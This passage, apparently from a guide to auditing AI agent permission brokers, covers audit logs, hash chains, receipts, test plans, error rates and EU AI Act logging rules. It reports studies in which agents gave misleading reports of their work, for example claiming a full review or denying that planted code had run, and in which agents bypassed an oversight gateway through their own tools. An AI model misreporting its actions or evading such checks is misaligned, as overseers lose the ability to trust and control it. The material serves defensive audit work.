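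Fixed rules that rely on a model's labels can also repeat its mistakes. Yan had a model sort tools by what they could do, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. These rules missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked and stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. Most of the misses remained because the model had been confident about those tools.

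A broker is safer if a model can add a question or a refusal but cannot remove an approval that a fixed rule requires. A mistaken model could then waste Hana's time, but it could not release her notes. Models can have more freedom over actions that are easy to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends considering reversibility in permission decisions, and by that test Ben's agent could edit a private draft without asking anyone. Sending the summary to Ana is different because it can't be undone once she has read it.

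## How a broker is audited and tested

Suppose that two months after Ana received the summary, a member of her team complains that Ana knew about their illness. The company needs to find out what Ben's agent read, who approved it and what Ana received, which it can do from good records. It also needs to know whether the broker makes the right decisions in general, including in rare situations such as an outage or an approval that Hana withdraws at the last moment. Records contain little about these situations, so the company has to create them deliberately to test the broker.

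### What to record about a task

Rerunning Ben's task would not show what happened the first time, because the model might make different calls, the notes may have changed, and Hana may have changed who can read them. Tallam therefore wants a record that a reviewer can assess without rerunning the task or looking up current permissions. It should show whether the agent had permission for each read at the time, whether its authority came from someone entitled to give it, whether policy allowed the combination, and whether the result was allowed to go to its recipient.

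| Question | What the broker records |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The person, the agent and its version, and the task grant |
| What did the agent read or change? | Each operation, with the source, its version, the fields and the people covered |
| Which rule applied? | The combination rule and its version, the sources it joined, the outcome and the reason |
| Who approved what? | The approver, the digest of the request record, and the receipt |
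| What went out, and to whom? | The recipient, the digest of the content, and whether it arrived |
| How did the task end? | When access closed and which copies the broker deleted |

For Ben's task, the log could look like this:

```
TASK T-4471

1  14:00:02  START     Ben, through HR agent 3.2
                       Grant: leave calendar, health notes,
                       one message to Ana. Ends 15:00
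2  14:00:05  READ      Leave calendar v212: nine people, past year
3  14:00:09  HELD      Health notes v7: absence lengths only
                       Would join: leave calendar v212
                       Rule absence-and-health v3: ASK
                       Reason: Ana may not read the notes
4  14:05:10  APPROVED  Hana, request record 7c1e, receipt R-118
5  14:05:11  READ      Health notes v7: absence lengths only
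                       Approval in force: yes
6  14:05:14  SENT      To Ana only, message e60b, delivered
                       Approval in force: yes
7  14:05:15  END       Access closed, working data deleted
```

The version numbers matter because the company may rewrite the rule before anyone complains, and the reviewer has to judge the decision by the rule in force when it was made. Silverlock also recommends that each entry distinguish reading data from creating, changing or deleting it, because an agent that read ten thousand records poses a different risk from one that modified them.

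Some proposed standards require less. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines an internet draft on agent authorisation that lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. These fields include the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that Ben's agent sent a message, but not that it went to Ana.

The broker should also record the requests it refuses. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* keeps rejected and escalated requests and every reviewer's vote, so that an auditor can distinguish a clear approval from a contested one. It treats missing evidence as a failure of authorisation. On that principle, the broker should withhold the health notes if it cannot write to its log.

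### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

An administrator who wants to hide a mistake might edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by calculating each entry's fingerprint from its own text and the fingerprint before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Suppose the agent had read diagnoses as well as absence lengths, and an administrator later deleted the words "and diagnoses" from the log. The fingerprints in this table are invented, and real ones are much longer.

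| Entry | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hana approves the use of absence lengths | a41f | a41f |
| Agent reads absence lengths and diagnoses | 7d09 | c3e2 |
| Broker sends the message to Ana | 52b8 | 91f6 |

A reviewer who recalculates the chain finds that it stops matching at the edited entry. If the administrator replaced 7d09 with c3e2, the fingerprint of the next entry would still be wrong.

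An administrator who controls the whole log could replace every later fingerprint too, and the chain would look intact. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that keeps its decisions in a hash chain. The paper acknowledges that the gateway can expose a complete rewrite only if someone outside holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the broker had sent 52b8 to the company's external auditor that evening, the auditor would notice that the log now ends in 91f6. Entries written since the last copy was sent could still be rewritten without detection, so the broker should send copies often.

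### Events that never reached the log

A chain protects only the entries it contains. If Ben's agent read the health notes through his browser session, the broker would write no entry and every fingerprint would still match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal because its recorder cannot detect events that never reach it. An entry that was false when it was written also passes the check.

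Kodathala tested the gateway with two agent runtimes that still had their own file, web and command tools switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

To find entries missing from the broker's log, an auditor needs a second record that neither the agent nor the broker writes. The notes server keeps a list of reads, and the mail server keeps a list of deliveries, so the auditor can compare these with the broker's log. A read that appears only on the notes server's list suggests that someone bypassed the broker, and one that appears only in the broker's log suggests a false entry or a fault. The comparison still misses reads of any copy of the notes on a server that keeps no list.

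### Receipts and the agent's own account

The log entry for Hana's approval shows only that the broker recorded one. Her receipt is stronger evidence because her device signed the request record. The company should keep the receipt with the full request record and her public key, since it needs all three to check the signature after she has changed phones.

A service that receives an agent's call can issue receipts too. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service signs a record of the call, so the agent's operator doesn't write the evidence. The mail server could confirm this way that it accepted one message for Ana. But an empty set of receipts could mean either that the agent did nothing or that it acted through services that issue none. The operator of the receipt log can withhold receipts, and a dishonest service can sign a false one. Only the owner's private key can decrypt the receipts,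 so losing it makes them all unreadable.

Asking the agent what it did would be much easier, but three 2026 studies found that agents' reports are unreliable:

- *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with logs in 5,115 sessions. The reports mentioned 9.4 per cent of the actions on average. Much of that gap is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims.
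- In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or kept quiet about the gap.
- *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) covers 62 trials in which an agent ran planted code. Only 13 of the final reports mentioned the security problem, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. Separate file-system logs showed that it had.

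Planted text can also shape the agent's report, because the agent writes it from the same context. The report may help a reviewer understand why the agent made a call, but the reviewer should use other records to establish what the agent did.

### Checking a claim against the records

A company may want to claim that Hana approves every release of her notes to an agent. Zhao argues that nobody can check this claim until the company specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Specifying these in advance stops the company from choosing the evidence after seeing it.

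In Zhao's example, a firm's agent sends documents by email, and the firm claims that a person approves every external email. The testable version of this claim is that every external email sent with an attachment in March had a prior approval naming the recipient and the attachment. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway. All the records are invented for teaching.

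| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three agree on the recipient, the attachment and a prior approval | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | The gateway delivered it after a click in the agent's chat, but the server has no approval | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | No surviving record shows an approval, but the server lost its log for that hour | Undecidable |

If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, the email tx-23 contradicts the firm's claim, no matter how many other records are missing. To support the claim, the firm would need evidence that the gateway recorded every email, and each email would have to meet the policy. Without a proven violation or complete evidence, the auditor gives the verdict "undecidable" and names the missing record.

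For Hana's notes, the auditor would compare the notes server's list of reads with the receipts. Even a perfect match would not show that Hana understood what she approved.

### Tracing the effects of an improper access

Suppose the review finds that the notes server had labelled a column wrongly, so the agent received diagnoses along with the absence lengths. Correcting the label doesn't fix what the agent has already produced. Tallam requires a system to identify every result of an improper access across all the agents involved, flag the results that people have received, and correct the permission so that the error doesn't recur.

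A dependency graph like the one in PCAS makes this search possible, because a reviewer can follow its arrows forwards from the improper read:

| Item that depends on the read | What to do |
|---|---|
| Working file | Confirm that the broker deleted it |
| Phrase in the agent's memory | Delete it, then trace every later task that retrieved it |
| Message to Ana | Check the text, and tell Hana what Ana received |
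| Staffing report that another agent based on the message | Hold it until someone has checked the figures |

The search will return too many items, because a graph built cautiously connects the read to everything the agent wrote afterwards. Reviewers can clear some of them quickly. For example, the message to Ana cannot contain a diagnosis, because Hana approved a sentence in which only one number could vary. A free-text summary would need careful reading. The graph covers only the company's systems, so if Ana mentioned the illness to a colleague, the reviewer can find out only by asking her.

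### A test plan

Testing the broker means giving it requests for which the company already knows the right answer. The tests should use invented employees and notes, so that a failure doesn't disclose anyone's health. This plan follows from the designs in earlier sections:

| Test | Right result |
|---|---|
| The agent holds the calendar and requests the notes for a summary to Ana | Ask Hana |
| Two sub-agents read one source each, then merge their replies | Ask Hana |
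| The agent finds health data in its memory and then reads the calendar | Ask Hana |
| Ben wants a briefing on absence that only he will read | Allow without asking |
| Chi asks how much leave she has left | Allow without asking |
| Ben wants a ranking of staff by likely sick leave | Refuse without asking |
| The agent uses Hana's approval after it expires | Refuse |
| Hana withdraws her approval just before the notes reach the agent | Withhold the notes |
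| The agent adds a recipient after Hana approves | Refuse |
| The policy service or the log stops working | Refuse, without falling back on Ben's login |
| The agent tries an old key, its built-in tools or a direct connection | No data, and no read on the notes server |
| The same request runs on notes with and without a serious illness | The same response both times |

Harmless requests are as important in a test as dangerous ones, because a test made up only of attacks can't reveal when a broker blocks legitimate requests. On a set of banking tasks from AgentDojo, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven calls that served an attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

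*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* describes a larger test of 10,000 simulated requests to change cloud systems, of which 7,600 were proper and 2,400 were unsafe. The unsafe requests included 650 that relied on out-of-date information and 300 that changed after approval. A perfect score on such a test shows that the software enforces its rules under controlled conditions, but the rules themselves may still be wrong.

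### Two error rates

The miss rate is the share of requests needing approval that the broker allowed without it. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the broker stopped. Suppose a company tests 1,000 requests:

| | Broker stopped it | Broker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed approval | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |

miss rate = 4 / 50 = 8 per cent

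false-alarm rate = 19 / 950 = 2 per cent

Overall accuracy would be misleading here, because the broker was right 97.7 per cent of the time, but one that never asked for approval would score 95 per cent. The low false-alarm rate also understates the burden on Hana. Harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that they made up 19 (29 per cent) of the 65 requests the broker stopped.

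Because the miss rate comes from only 50 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 per cent. Even if the broker had missed none of the 50, the true rate could plausibly be nearly 6 per cent. The company should therefore test many more requests that need approval than would turn up in a random sample of its work.

### Testing forbidden and permitted uses in pairs

A broker can reduce its misses by stopping anything that looks sensitive. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, devised a test that gives no credit for this. Each pair consists of a forbidden use of some data and a use that the task requires, both in the same scenario. For example, the data may be identical while the permission changes, or one task may involve two similar records with opposite permissions. The score for a pair is

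C = (1 − D) × A

where D is 1 if the forbidden use goes ahead and A is 1 if the required use succeeds. Otherwise each is 0. A broker that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that allows everything.

The score has to be calculated for each pair before averaging. Suppose a broker refuses both uses in half the pairs and allows both in the rest. D and A each average 0.5, and putting those averages into the formula gives 0.25. But the broker didn't handle any pair correctly, so its real score is 0.

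In the experiments, several agents combine pieces of data. In a simple example, one agent contributes "12", another contributes "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. No message contains the whole code, so checking each message separately would not detect it. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the agents' proposals and the policy the same and changed only whether the reviewing software examined the pieces separately or together.

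| Review | Forbidden uses carried out | Required uses completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each piece separately | 413 of 480 | 459 of 480 |
| All pieces together | 0 of 480 | 459 of 480 |

This is the closest published measurement to a test of the central claim about brokers, that checking each source separately misses what their combination reveals. The size of the difference depends partly on the choice to let an action proceed when the software could not identify the protected data. Refusing in those cases would have stopped more forbidden uses, but also some required ones.

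Another experiment shows why a label such as "health data" is not enough. It paired forbidden records with permitted ones of the same kind. Software that recognised only the category of the data withheld most of the forbidden values, but it never got both halves of a pair right because it could not tell the two records apart. Once it tracked the identity of each record and a fixed check enforced the decision, it got about 99 per cent of pairs right. No forbidden value went out word for word across 2,304 trials, though the test did not count paraphrases.

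Reviewing all the pieces together could also fail. When Zhang and colleagues spread the data as widely as possible across the team, the software had every piece but failed to connect them in 19 of 168 cases. Tests of a broker should therefore vary how many agents share the work. In another test, the policy changed during the task. A single attempt at repair avoided the wrong action, but the system produced the action that the new policy allowed only after it reread the policy. A test of revoked approvals should also check that Ana still gets the summary based on the calendar alone.

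Most of these scenarios are artificial, so they don't show how often agents assemble forbidden data in ordinary work. When models wrote the messages themselves, the forbidden data came together in only 3 of 60 pairs, and the check blocked all three. The required use succeeded in 15 of the 60, mostly because the agents failed to put the pieces together. The software was also given the record to look for in advance. Ana's inference about a colleague's illness is harder to test because no database holds it as a record. No human approver took part, so the study doesn't measure how well Hana would decide.

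### Reviewing permissions

Task templates go out of date as work changes. Silverlock proposes a review in which the system suggests removing a permission if many successful runs never used it. If the broker keeps refusing a request and tasks fail as a result, the system can suggest adding the permission, but only if the request fits the purpose of the task and the source's owner supports it.

A person decides on each suggestion, because the counts can mislead. For example, a permission that nobody has used for months may be needed in a rare emergency. An approved change applies only to later tasks, so an agent cannot widen its own access by failing repeatedly.

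For a broker that controls combinations, the review should cover pairs of permissions as well as single ones. Suppose the absence template allows both the calendar and the notes and, according to the log, agents use each often but rarely in the same task. Each permission looks necessary on its own, but the company could still split the template in two so that most tasks could never combine the sources. Nobody appears to have tested this extension of Silverlock's proposal.

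### The log is sensitive too

The log of Ben's task shows that someone used health data to explain absence in a team of nine. A year of such logs would show which teams HR keeps asking about and which managers received the answers. Even if each entry is harmless on its own, the log combines them and so may be sensitive itself.

In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what someone could learn from records of this kind. They created 1,000 fictional users and had an agent carry out four tasks for each, on travel, health, shopping and career learning. A language model then tried to work out 17 facts about each user, such as citizenship and religion, from the agent's tool calls, without seeing the conversations.

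| What the model could see | Facts guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the list of facts to guess | 18.0 |
| Tool calls from one task | 26.3 |
| Tool calls from all four tasks, linked to one user | 32.8 |

The model rarely recovered names or other identifiers, getting only 35 right out of 16,000. But a company's log already names the people involved, so the model's failure to recover names offers them little protection. Given the calls from one task, the model identified religion correctly half the time. The users and their requests were synthetic, so real logs may reveal more or less.

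The details that help an auditor most also revealed the most. With only the names and order of the tools, the model scored 14.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the arguments of each call raised this to 27.7 per cent. The arguments include the recipient, the team and the dates, which a reviewer needs to judge Ben's task. The draft standard's minimum fields would allow a log to omit them, which protects privacy but makes the log much less useful.

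A better compromise is to keep the operations, rules and digests in the main log and store the arguments separately, encrypted until a reviewer has a reason to open a particular task. Kodathala's gateway can erase a person's encrypted data without deleting the log entry, so the hash chain stays intact. Duan and colleagues suggest keeping traces for less time and limiting the links between sessions, though they did not test these defences. Some links must remain so that an improper access can be traced through later tasks. The broker could treat a search across many tasks as a combination of sensitive data and require approval for it.

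A digest can reveal the message it was made from if there are few possible messages. The message to Ana is a fixed sentence with a whole number from 0 to 100, so anyone who has the log and knows the sentence could calculate all 101 digests and see which one matches. The broker can prevent this by using a keyed function such as HMAC and storing the key separately from the log.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

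The EU AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the requirement. According to the National Law Review, the amendment moved the start date for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex sets 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendment did not change the wording of the logging articles.

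Whether Ben's agent counts as high-risk would depend on its use. A tool that helps evaluate employees is much more likely to qualify than one that only adds up days of leave. The rules cover a system in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the main duty. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks and major changes, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. It doesn't require other systems to record which sources an agent combined or who approved it. A company could therefore comply with Article 12 and still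 be unable to answer the complaint from Ana's team.

Article 19 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, also requires the provider of a system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, requires something different. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) notes that Article 26(6), which covers organisations that use a high-risk system, sets the same minimum for automatically generated logs. Ben's company would have to choose a period long enough to investigate complaints and short enough to justify keeping records about its employees' health.
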